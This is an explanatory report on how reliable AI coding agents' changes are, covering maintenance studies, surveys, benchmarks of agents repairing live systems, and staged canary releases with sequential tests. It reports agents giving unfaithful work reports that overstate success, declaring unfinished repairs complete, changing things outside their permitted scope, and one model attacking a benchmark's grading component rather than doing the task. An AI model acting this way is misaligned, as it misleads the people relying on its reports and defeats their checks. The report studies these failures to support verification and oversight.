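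At the end, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of humans' lines were still in place, but agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. Xia and Miller then compared lines of the same age in the same project and allowed for the type of file. In that comparison, agents' lines changed or disappeared at 1.11 times the rate of humans' lines. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference.

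Developers and agents made corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts of earlier changes) to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate than to humans' lines. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines. The interval for the 46% runs from 2% to 108%, so the data support a difference but leave its size very uncertain. Some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no signature, which would make the measured difference too small. However, a bug fix can change a line that was not itself wrong.

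Xia and Miller also asked why agents' code needed more maintenance in some projects than in others. The clearest link was with unreviewed merges. For every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the maintenance of agents' code relative to humans' code was about 6% higher. This is limited support for review, because the figure covers all maintenance, including new features and tidying up, and Xia and Miller did not test the link for bug fixes alone. The association only just reaches statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they examined together explain 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be careless or fast-moving in other ways, which could explain the link.

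The study offers no such support for testing. Its text says that projects with weaker testing tended to have more trouble with agents' code, but the estimate in its table is in the opposite direction and is not statistically significant. The study also measured testing crudely, using the share of changed files that were test files, which does not capture how good the tests were.

He and colleagues found more reassuring results at the company that set out to double its output. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that were reverts fell slightly.

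Since a team can also repair an error without a revert, He and colleagues looked at follow-up fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. That increase alone doesn't show that the AI-written code was faulty, because people who use AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind. As a placebo comparison, the researchers checked how often the same developers opened a pull request for a new feature, which an error in the earlier code should not cause. New features became more likely by almost as much, and the estimated difference of 0.3 percentage points could easily be chance. The developers seem to have been busier, with no sign that they spent more of their time on repairs.

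The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. It counts only fixes by the same author, so it misses errors that a colleague repaired. It also counts that author's fixes to any part of the project. Fixes followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week, and most of them probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

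A third study, Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), compares individual agents. Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by humans from December 2024 to July 2025, and followed the 26,283 merged ones for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin and 11.5% of those by humans. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

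The gap between agents is large, but it may reflect differences in projects and tasks more than differences in code quality. The human changes came from 810 projects, which also contained 9,750 pull requests by agents. The Codex figure alone covers 17,756 changes, so a large share of them must have come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. Kraishan also identified reverts by searching for certain wording in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses bad code that a team rewrites without describing the change as a revert, and it can count reverts of other changes to the same file.

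Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the same public collection of pull requests and got a less favorable result for agents. They searched for later fixes to the same files within 30 days, then had a language model judge whether each fix repaired the specific earlier change. A human checked a sample of the repairs the model confirmed and judged 90% of them genuine. Confirmed repairs followed 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. Half of the repairs came in the first week, and the agent that made the original change usually made the repair.

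The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measure different things. A team that finds a small error usually corrects it with another edit and keeps the rest of the change, so bug fixes can increase while reverts stay flat. Consistent with this, Xia and Miller found more bug fixes to agents' code but no clear difference in reverts. The two studies that tied a fix to a particular line or change both found more fixes for agents, while He and colleagues used a much looser link. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data show how loose that link is. Of 1,032 agent pull requests with a later fix to the same file, only 203 had a fix that repaired the earlier change.

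The settings also differ. The study by He and colleagues covered one company with its own staff and an unlimited AI budget, while the others covered public projects, where outsiders may submit work. None of the studies assigned tasks to agents at random, and people may give agents the easier jobs. The data from Kraishan and from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues end in July 2025, before several generations of better models. In public projects, agents' code has most likely needed somewhat more bug fixing than humans' code, but nobody appears to have shown the same inside companies yet.

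These counts all leave out errors that nobody has found, so the shop's tax code would count as healthy while customers kept paying the wrong amount. A longer follow-up would help a little, but neither a 30-day nor a 90-day window would include an error that goes unnoticed for five months.

Merged changes also aren't always deployed. A project may publish a new version only every few months, or keep a new feature switched off until it is ready. Many public projects are libraries, which other programmers download and may not update for years. He and colleagues had no access to the company's release records, so they can't say how many of the additional changes reached customers. The rates of fixes and reverts therefore describe the quality of the code that projects accepted, but are a poor guide to how often users encountered errors.

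### Surveys about incidents

Surveys cover failures in live systems directly, but they are weaker evidence. The best-known recent figure comes from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July and August 2026 Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage in the previous six months linked to its use of AI coding tools.

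Undo benefits if companies worry about bugs in AI-written code, and the leaders surveyed answered from their own impressions. The larger problem is that the survey asked whether there was at least one incident linked to AI-written code, and large companies have many incidents. If a company had ten incidents in six months, and AI wrote 15% of its code and that code failed as often as human code, the chance that at least one incident involved AI-written code would be about 80%. The survey result is therefore roughly what one would expect even if AI-written code were no worse than human code.

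## Checking the agent's report against the running system

Once a change is live, the owner usually learns how it went from the agent's report. For the shop, this might be "Added the reduced rate for children's shoes. All tests pass. Deployed successfully." All of this could be true even if some customers are charged the wrong tax. The owner can compare the report with the record of what the agent did, or examine the live system. Comparing the report with the record takes less effort, and software can do much of it, but it doesn't show whether the change works for customers.

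### How often work reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They took one complete report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that were clearly about work the agent had done. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and the log of the agent's commands, and a second verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful, whether or not it was deliberate, if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported.

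Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share for these sessions may be somewhat higher, because Yang and colleagues left a claim unresolved when they couldn't settle it from the log. The figure may also not apply to companies, since the sessions come from early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to publish their logs.

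Yang and colleagues categorized a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page sent its own limit of 100 with each request, so the new default had no effect. The other claims misreported what had happened, gave a wrong technical explanation, or relied on evidence about a different file or version. Users probably notice a missing feature more easily than evidence from the wrong version, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

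Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's behavior. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while such episodes became rarer overall. The growth isn't statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools alone, so some of it may come from the spread of command-line agents, which had more inaccurate self-reporting.

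Agents also often finish without checking their last edit. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 working sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes with code edits (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without an independent check, such as a test run, after the last edit. Agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check in between. These figures measure how often claims of completion lacked support, not how often they were false, since many of the unchecked edits may have been fine.

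An agent that checks its work can still be misled by the cases it checks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The coding agents could test each build on two example cases, and the researchers then graded it on six hidden ones. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The gap is probably larger than in ordinary work, because the hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out. The study also found that some agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

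### Comparing a report with the record of the work

Yang and colleagues built a detector for unfaithful claims using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. They gave it a complete work report and the record of everything before it, including the user's requests, the agent's commands and the output. The detector picks out the claims it can check, finds the entries relevant to each one, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with a quotation and a reason. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers had found. For example, it checks which of the required outcomes and conditions the record covers when the agent claims success, and which version was tested when the agent reports a test result.

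For example, an agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded them when the user clicked a "Load more" button, and the detector flagged the difference.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Those two rates combine into an F1 score of 88.91% for unfaithful claims. The F1 score for faithful claims was 97.21%, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, was 93.06%. The average slightly overstates how well the detector handles unfaithful claims, which matter more here. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

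The detector is accurate enough for reviewers to use in deciding where to look, but it misses about one false claim in eight. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors.

Sometimes the record contains what a reviewer needs to know about the live system. In another of their cases, an agent sent off a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result in the record was real, but it was for an older version of the program, which was still running. The new version had not started. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by comparing the two version numbers.

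However, the record covers only what the agent did and looked at. If the shop's agent runs the tests, deploys the code and receives a success message, the record supports everything in its report. But the record has no result for a detector to compare with the report if the agent never tried an order with a blank category.

A record can even support a false claim. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a business application with a database fault and ran a separate process that restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had just made a test entry in the database that happened to succeed before the fault returned. A detector that read the record would have found a successful test right before the claim. Measuring the application after the agent stopped exposed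 all 11 false reports. The setup was artificial, so these results don't show how often this happens in practice.

### Two checks on a running application

Fu and colleagues' benchmark contains 20 repair tasks on three applications: the online-shop software Saleor, a business administration program, and a workplace chat system that the researchers built themselves. In each task, they plant one or more faults, such as a bad setting or a code defect, while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent can read measurements and logs and has limited permission to make changes. It has one hour but can declare the repair finished sooner.

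Two groups of checks, which the researchers call gates, then decide whether the repair passes. The outcome gate measures the service for 180 seconds after the agent has stopped, while new requests keep arriving. It compares the share of successful requests, the response times and the error rate with limits taken from the healthy application before any trial. Stopping the agent first matters because it could otherwise keep a broken service looking normal by restarting programs or clearing queues.

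The safety gate checks for repairs that work for three minutes but are unsound. The researchers restart the affected service, or repeat the event that triggered the fault, and check that the corrected setting is still in place. They also check that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data and safeguards are intact. An agent can't pass by deleting every message waiting in an overloaded queue or by giving a program far more access than it needs.

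A trial passes only if it clears both gates, and missing evidence counts as a failure. The grading uses no language model. For each task, the researchers also confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The agent can't see the checks, which is a sensible precaution because in an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the system's grading component instead of completing the task.

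Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models at different levels of reasoning effort. The best combination of model and effort passed 64.3% of its trials. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across its effort settings, at 59.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.0%. For the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, which could be chance, while the average cost rose by a factor of 2.3.

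The researchers classified 1,948 failures. The classes overlap, so one failed trial can appear in several rows:

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The planted fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
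| The agent ran out of time or steps without declaring the repair finished | 317 |

Agents also tended to declare partial repairs complete. In the twelve tasks with several faults, they carried out part of the correct repair in 595 trials and declared it finished in 549 of these. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

The gates caught different problems. In 990 trials, the service performed normally for the full three minutes, but the repair failed the safety gate. In 246 trials, the repair was safe but the service had not recovered. An owner who checked only whether the service was working would have accepted all 990 repairs. The paper's tables disagree slightly on the total number of failures, so small differences between its counts mean little.

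### Why correct repairs still failed

The agent carried out every action in the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but only 966 of those trials passed.

In 340 trials, the agent followed the rules but declared success before the service had recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress or a queue was still emptying. More often, the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records or a large backlog. In most of these trials, the service didn't return to normal during the 180 seconds, so a slightly longer wait might not have been enough.

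The shop would face the same problem after correcting its tax code. New orders would have the right tax, but old orders in the database and any unsent invoices would still be wrong. Checking only new orders would make the repair look complete.

A system can also stay broken after the original cause has gone. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, includes such a case. In a hotel-booking application, each internal request times out after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief overload makes all the requests time out together, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the original strain has passed. An agent that sees the processor return to normal could easily conclude too early that the problem is over.

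In another 329 trials, the repair failed a safety check, which Fu and colleagues describe as agents undoing their own success. In 145 of them, the agent moved a database maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the number of connections a program could open to the database, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that stopped making changes after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of the last correct action did better than those that took five minutes or more. The difference averaged 20 percentage points. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the repair under traffic and otherwise leave it alone.

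This is reasonable advice, but the comparison doesn't prove that it works. An agent that sees bad measurements has a reason to keep working, so a failing repair may lead to the extra changes as well as result from them. The study didn't assign some agents to wait and watch while others carried on as usual. Still, an owner can enforce the wait by blocking further changes once the agent declares success and having separate software take the measurements.

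### What weaker definitions of success let through

Fu and colleagues describe two earlier benchmarks that also use running applications but accept a repair on less evidence. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench accepts it when the alert clears. Many companies watch the same two signals after a change, so the weaknesses of these checks matter outside research.

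A running service can still give wrong answers, as with the shop's tax error, and an alert can clear because the agent treated only the symptom. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defects. An alert that measures recent errors may clear after each restart, then return once the loop stops.

SREGym has a stricter check, which tests whether the planted fault is gone and whether users' requests succeed again. Fu and colleagues note, however, that its description mentions no waiting period or restart after the repair. For the shop, the different definitions would leave these gaps:

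| Definition of success | Used by | What could still be wrong at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Every service is up | AIOpsLab | The checkout runs but rejects half of all orders |
| The alert has cleared | ITBench | A script restarts the checkout whenever errors build up |
| The fault is gone and requests succeed | Clark and colleagues | The corrected tax rate disappears at the next restart |
| The service stays normal for 180 seconds under traffic | Fu and colleagues, outcome gate alone | The agent deleted waiting orders to shorten a queue |
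| The service stays normal, and the repair lasts, keeps to its scope and preserves data | Fu and colleagues, both gates | A wrong amount that none of the measurements covers |

Clark and colleagues' results also show that a convincing explanation in a work report is weak evidence that the repair worked. They had each agent submit a diagnosis before its repair and graded the two separately. When the diagnosis was correct, the repair succeeded in 68 to 89% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still succeeded in 22 to 62% of cases, because some agents applied a standard remedy that happened to work and others noticed that the fault persisted and kept trying. An owner who rejects every repair with a faulty explanation would reject some that worked, although a fix that nobody understands is harder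 to rely on later.

### How agents compare with human administrators

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with people. It contains 106 scenarios in which something is wrong with a running database in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Success required measurable recovery, or removal of the fault, without breaking safety constraints. Human database administrators succeeded in 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system in 17.9%.

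Across 848 automated runs, the diagnosis was correct in 32.7%, the database recovered in 19.6%, and the repair was successful and safe in 12.4%. More than a third of the successful repairs seem to have broken a safety constraint, and an owner who checked only for recovery would have accepted them. The share of runs with a safe, successful repair fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

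The gap has probably narrowed since the study came out in July 2026. Two of the eight automated systems used GPT-5.5, and stronger models have followed. In November, *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 454 database problems. An agent using GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 56.24, and most agents scored below 45. These scores can't show how much the gap has closed, because they combine the database's recovery with a language model's rating of the written diagnosis. The paper also used problems chosen because they had been difficult for a reference agent, and its main results include no human score.

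Agents do much worse when several faults are active at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) planted about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at any time, and gave agents a stream of alerts without indicating which were related. A repair counted only if the agent acted on an affected service and the symptoms then cleared and stayed clear before the researchers removed the fault themselves. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, with most of the points coming from grouping alerts and locating faults. In the main comparison, no agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

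Tian and colleagues used relatively weak models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of less than $8 per run, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. The low repair rate is therefore weak evidence about the best agents available now. But the study also measured whether the agent made things worse, which is useful and which an owner could easily overlook. They repeated the same faults with no agent and compared how much traffic failed or was slow. With Kimi K2.5, several systems did more harm than good, and the worst raised the amount of affected traffic to 150.5% of the level without an agent. The same system reduced it to 93.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. In another system, 34.9% of the agent's interventions reached services outside the incident it was working on.

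### How closely benchmark faults resemble real ones

Researchers have made the faults in these benchmarks more realistic. Tian and colleagues introduce some faults through code changes that look reasonable and pass the service's unit tests. They also match their mix of faults to a study of incidents at a large cloud service, where code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt some of their database problems from a company's incident records. Clark and colleagues add brief, harmless disturbances, which made every agent they tested diagnose problems correctly less often.

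The test environments are less realistic, because the traffic is artificial and many of the applications are demonstration programs. Fu and colleagues use real software for two of their three applications, but 13 of their 20 tasks run on the chat system they built. They warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of production system. Tian and colleagues say they chose so many simultaneous faults to stress the agents, and that a normal hour would have fewer.

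A bigger difference for silent errors is that the researchers know what they planted, so they can choose a measurement that reveals the fault and confirm that it works before the first trial. In most of these tasks, the agent also learns at the start that something is wrong. The shop's owner has neither advantage when an agent's edit changes the tax on 1 order in 200. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence on whether agents can repair a known problem and recognise when they have finished, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone would notice a problem that has no symptom.

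### The first minutes after a change

An owner can use most of the same checks on an ordinary change. Some of the work comes first. Before the agent starts, somebody should record the normal range of the main measurements and list what the agent may change. Setting the limits in advance, as Fu and colleagues did, prevents people from adjusting them later to fit a disappointing result. After the change, a sensible order is:

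1. Block further changes by the agent, then confirm which version and settings the servers are actually using. This would have exposed the "deployed and healthy" report within seconds.
2. Carry out the task once on the live system and compare the result with an answer worked out beforehand. The shop could place one test order for shoes with a category and one for shoes without.
3. Compare the files, settings and records that changed with the permitted list, and check that protected data are still there.
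4. Watch failed requests, response times and queues under real traffic. The benchmark's 180 seconds is only a starting point, and the shop should wait at least as long as its slowest queue normally takes to empty.
5. Look for damage from before a repair, such as wrongly taxed orders, duplicate records or unsent invoices.
6. Restart one server, or safely repeat the event that caused the original fault, then repeat steps 2 and 4.

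If a check fails, the owner should treat the agent's next correction as a new change and start again from the first step. Otherwise, an agent that keeps adjusting a live system can break a good repair after somebody has checked it. The work report should also state what remains untested. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and then assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin froze on the user's next attempt. They suggest that the agent should have reported that the test succeeded but that startup in the real program still needed checking.

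Not every step suits every system. A small company with only one server may be unable to restart it during the day, and a test order may trigger a real delivery. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on agents' changes, so there is no good estimate of how many errors it would catch.

This procedure would miss many silent errors. The shop receives about 417 orders in three minutes, and step 4 would not pick out the two or so with the wrong tax. The test order in step 2 reveals the problem only if somebody thinks to leave the category blank. A small rise in failed requests is also hard to tell from normal variation without servers on the old version for comparison. A fault in the daily refresh of the tax rates would not show until the next morning.

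## Releasing a change to a few servers first and comparing

A staged release leaves most servers on the old version for a while, so that engineers can compare the two versions under the same traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, followed by an evaluation. For the shop, it could work like this:

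1. The release system installs the new version on a canary group that handles 1% of orders, chosen at random.
2. It selects comparable servers on the old version as the control group.
3. Both groups serve customers for a fixed waiting period, which engineers often call "bake time".
4. Health checks compare the two groups and return a verdict of pass or fail.
5. After a pass, the release expands to 10% of orders, then half, then all, with a new wait and verdict each time. After a failure, the system rolls the canary group back, or stops and calls an engineer.

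Releasing a change to a few servers first limits the damage from a bad version. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. But an engineer watching the whole service also sees only a 1% error rate, which may look like normal variation. The monitoring therefore has to report each version separately.

Companies also choose which users receive a change first. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, releases software to its own employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). This protects paying customers, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use will get through the early stages.

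### Why a control group works better than a fixed limit

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's payments fail on a quiet night and 1.5% fail during a sale, when the banks respond slowly. A health check with a fixed limit of 1% would stop every release during a sale. At night, it would pass a new version that raised failures from 0.5% to 0.9%. A control group of servers running the old version avoids both mistakes because the sale affects them too, and the check measures only the difference between the two groups.

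Comparing the same servers before and after the change is a weaker substitute. Google calls it risky because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. For instance, this comparison might set a working day against a weekend if the release is on a Monday.

A control group only helps if the change doesn't affect it. The two groups usually share databases and networks, so a new version that overloads a shared database also slows the old version, and the comparison shows little difference. Google therefore recommends some absolute limits alongside the comparison. Changes to stored data can affect both groups equally. If an agent's script deletes the categories of some children's shoes, both versions of the shop's software read the same damaged product list and charge the same wrong tax.

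Google suggests comparing at most about a dozen measurements, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poorer choice because it can rise without affecting users. A small early canary should rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leave subtler signs for later stages with more traffic.

### Meta's health checks

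The most detailed recent account of such a system comes from KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*. Their Service Health Checker covers thousands of services, and every change to code or configuration has to pass it on the way into production. Each check has three parts:

- A query fetches a measurement, such as the share of requests that end in an error. The service's owner writes it once, and the release system fills in which servers belong to the canary and control groups.
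- A threshold turns the measurement into a pass or fail. It can be a fixed limit or a comparison with the control group. It can also tolerate a few bad readings and specify what happens if data are missing.
- A rule states which stages of the release the check applies to. Some checks make no sense on a very small canary, where a handful of errors could be chance.

The rule for missing data is easy to overlook. An agent's edit might break the code that reports errors, and a check that counts missing data as zero errors would then pass the release.

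When a release is ready to move to the next stage, the release system queries the Service Health Checker for the result of its checks. If a check fails, most of Meta's systems roll back automatically, while some pause and call an engineer. The owner receives the name of the failed check, the measurement and a link to the details.

A change can also harm a service that belongs to another team. Meta identifies each service's critical dependencies by finding services whose measurements have moved together with its own in the past. During a release, it also runs the checks of those dependencies. At the shop, this could catch a tax edit that made the invoice program crash, but it would catch a wrong invoice amount only if one of the invoice program's checks covered amounts.

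### False alarms and checks that go out of date

According to KL and colleagues, false alarms were the biggest problem with Meta's health checks. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuation crossed them. Some checks ran on groups that were too small, and others reacted to unreliable services that the owner couldn't fix. Each false alarm delayed a release and the ones queued behind it. When most alarms were false, engineers stopped investigating them (alarm fatigue), and some tried to have the checks deleted.

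Checks also go out of date when a service gains new dependencies, its traffic changes, or a library starts producing a new kind of error, and nobody updates the check. This probably happens faster when agents change the service every day, though KL and colleagues don't measure it.

Meta responded by grading the checks. Every day, a program compares the checks' verdicts with what happened afterwards, such as whether an engineer dismissed the alarm or somebody tried the same change again after a rollback. It then labels each alarm true or false and estimates the quality of each check. Owners can then backtest a revised check by replaying it against 30 days of minute-by-minute measurements. This shows how many known incidents the new version would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised, before it affects any release.

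Most owners never changed the default checks that came with a new service, so improving the defaults did more than helping individual owners write better checks. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did.

Over one year, the false-positive rate across Meta fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failed checks and found that the reported rate was too low by only 0.5%. KL and colleagues don't define the rate exactly, but it is probably the share of failed checks that were false alarms, since those are what the engineers reviewed.

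The paper gives no figure for misses. This is a serious gap because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the thresholds, and the paper warns that a check so loose that it never fires catches nothing. Meta estimates how much each check catches, so it may know that misses did not increase, but it hasn't published the numbers. It also says the system prevents a "significant number" of incidents each year, but not how many.

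Meta's grading can also count correct alarms as false. If nobody noticed an error during the 30 days, the history records it as normal operation. A new check that detected the error would appear to raise a false alarm, and its owner might loosen it. Similarly, if an engineer or agent resubmits a rejected change and nobody complains, the first alarm can look false even if it was right.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an older Google system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and learned from past releases what was normal for each service. If a user kept retrying a release that had failed for a good reason, the system eventually accepted the dangerous behavior as normal. Some users also ignored a failed verdict and pushed a broken release. An agent told to retry until the release succeeds could make such a system accept dangerous behavior much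 faster than a person could, so a company should limit the agent's retries or require a changed version each time.

Davidovič and Beyer also explain why good figures on benefits and misses are rare. The team couldn't tell how bad a prevented outage would have been, so they settled on reviewing reports of large outages to find those that their system could have prevented but didn't. This helps find missing features, but it leaves out errors that never led to an outage report.

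### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Engineers have to decide how large a difference between canary and control is too large to be chance. An ordinary significance test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the two versions were equally good. With a test at the 5% level, engineers reject 5% of harmless releases, as long as they choose the sample size beforehand and run the test once.

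Engineers running a canary release have good reason to check the results before the planned period ends, because a bad version harms customers for as long as it runs. But each check gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold that stops the release. With ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. If the engineers keep checking indefinitely, they will eventually reject even a harmless release.

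Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix were making this mistake. To show its effect, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canary releases in which both groups' data came from the same distribution. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. A sequential test, which allows for any number of checks, raised none.

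Few engineers check the results 5,000 times, so the standard tests would raise fewer false alarms than this in practice. The sequential test needs stronger evidence at any given moment than a test that engineers run only once, because it limits false alarms over an unlimited period.

At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues compare the whole spread of a measurement, since a new version can leave the average unchanged while a few customers wait much longer for a film to start. Their test detected longer waits after about 65 seconds in one release and a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds in another. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. However, they chose these two successes as examples, Netflix has enormous traffic, and they don't report how many bad releases the test missed.

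### A sequential test for counting errors

A simpler test works for events that engineers can count, such as failed payments. It comes from Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*. Suppose the canary group handles a share q of the traffic in the comparison. If the new version is no better or worse than the old one, each new error has a probability q of falling in the canary group. After n errors, x of them in the canary group, the engineers calculate this ratio:

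R = B(a + x, b + n − x) / [B(a, b) × q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)]

The part with q is the probability of the observed sequence of errors if the versions are equally good. The rest is the probability of the same sequence averaged over the possible values of the canary's true share. The numbers a and b set the weight of each value, and the engineers must choose them before the release. With a = b = 1, all shares from 0 to 1 get equal weight. B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(r, s) = (r − 1)! × (s − 1)! / (r + s − 1)!.

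R starts at 1. The engineers stop the release when R reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability they will accept. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20.

The rule works because, for a harmless release, R behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The next error may raise or lower R, but on average leaves it unchanged. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. Likewise, R for a harmless release has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, no matter how often the engineers check it.

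As a small example, take two groups of equal size, so q = 1/2, with a = b = 1. The first error falls in the control group and all later ones fall in the canary group:

| Errors so far (n) | Errors in the canary group (x) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 512 / 90 = 5.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,024 / 110 = 9.3 |
| 11 | 10 | 2,048 / 132 = 15.5 |
| 12 | 11 | 4,096 / 156 = 26.3 |

The release stops at the twelfth error. An ordinary two-sided test would have given a significant result at the ninth, with a p-value of about 4%. The three extra errors are needed because the results are checked continuously.

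The choice of a and b matters more when the canary is small. If q is 1% and a = b = 1, the release stops if the very first error is in the canary group, because R is then 50. The 5% guarantee still holds, but few engineers would want to stop a release over one error. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the weight around q when large differences are unlikely. With a = 1 and b = 99, if the first errors are all in the canary group, the release stops at the fourth, when R = 22.6. The shop's 1% canary receives about 1.4 orders a minute, so if an agent's edit broke the checkout completely, the release would stop after about three minutes.

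The test also works when traffic changes. If a sale doubles the number of errors in both groups, the chance that the next error falls in the canary group is still q. However, the errors must be independent. One customer who retries a failed payment ten times adds ten errors to the same group, so the shop should count affected customers instead.

R also rises if the canary group has surprisingly few errors. The new version may be better, or the edit may have stopped the program from reporting errors. When the test counts good events, such as films starting successfully, a drop is a direct sign of trouble. Lindon and Malek describe a release at a large streaming company in which a bug affected about 60% of devices, and the test detected the drop in starts in less than a second.

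### What a 1% canary can find at the shop

The shop's tax error is much harder to detect. A 1% canary receives 2,000 orders a day, and 10 of them have the wrong tax. Since 1 in 10 affected customers complains, the error adds one refund request a day to the usual 20, which raises the rate from 1.00% to 1.05%. The daily number of refund requests typically varies by four or five by chance alone.

The next table shows how many canary orders a conventional test needs to detect rises of different sizes. It assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detection, and the rest of the shop as the control group.

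| Refund requests in the canary group | Canary orders needed | Time at 2,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% instead of 1.00% | about 1,000 | half a day |
| 1.20% instead of 1.00% | about 21,000 | 10 days |
| 1.05% instead of 1.00% | about 320,000 | 160 days |

The number of orders needed grows roughly with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, would still take about 125 days. A sequential test doesn't solve the problem either. Lindon and Malek show that how fast R grows depends on how far the canary's true share of events is from q. Here the share rises only from 1.00% to 1.05%, so reaching the threshold of 20 would take about four months on average, even with the best weights.

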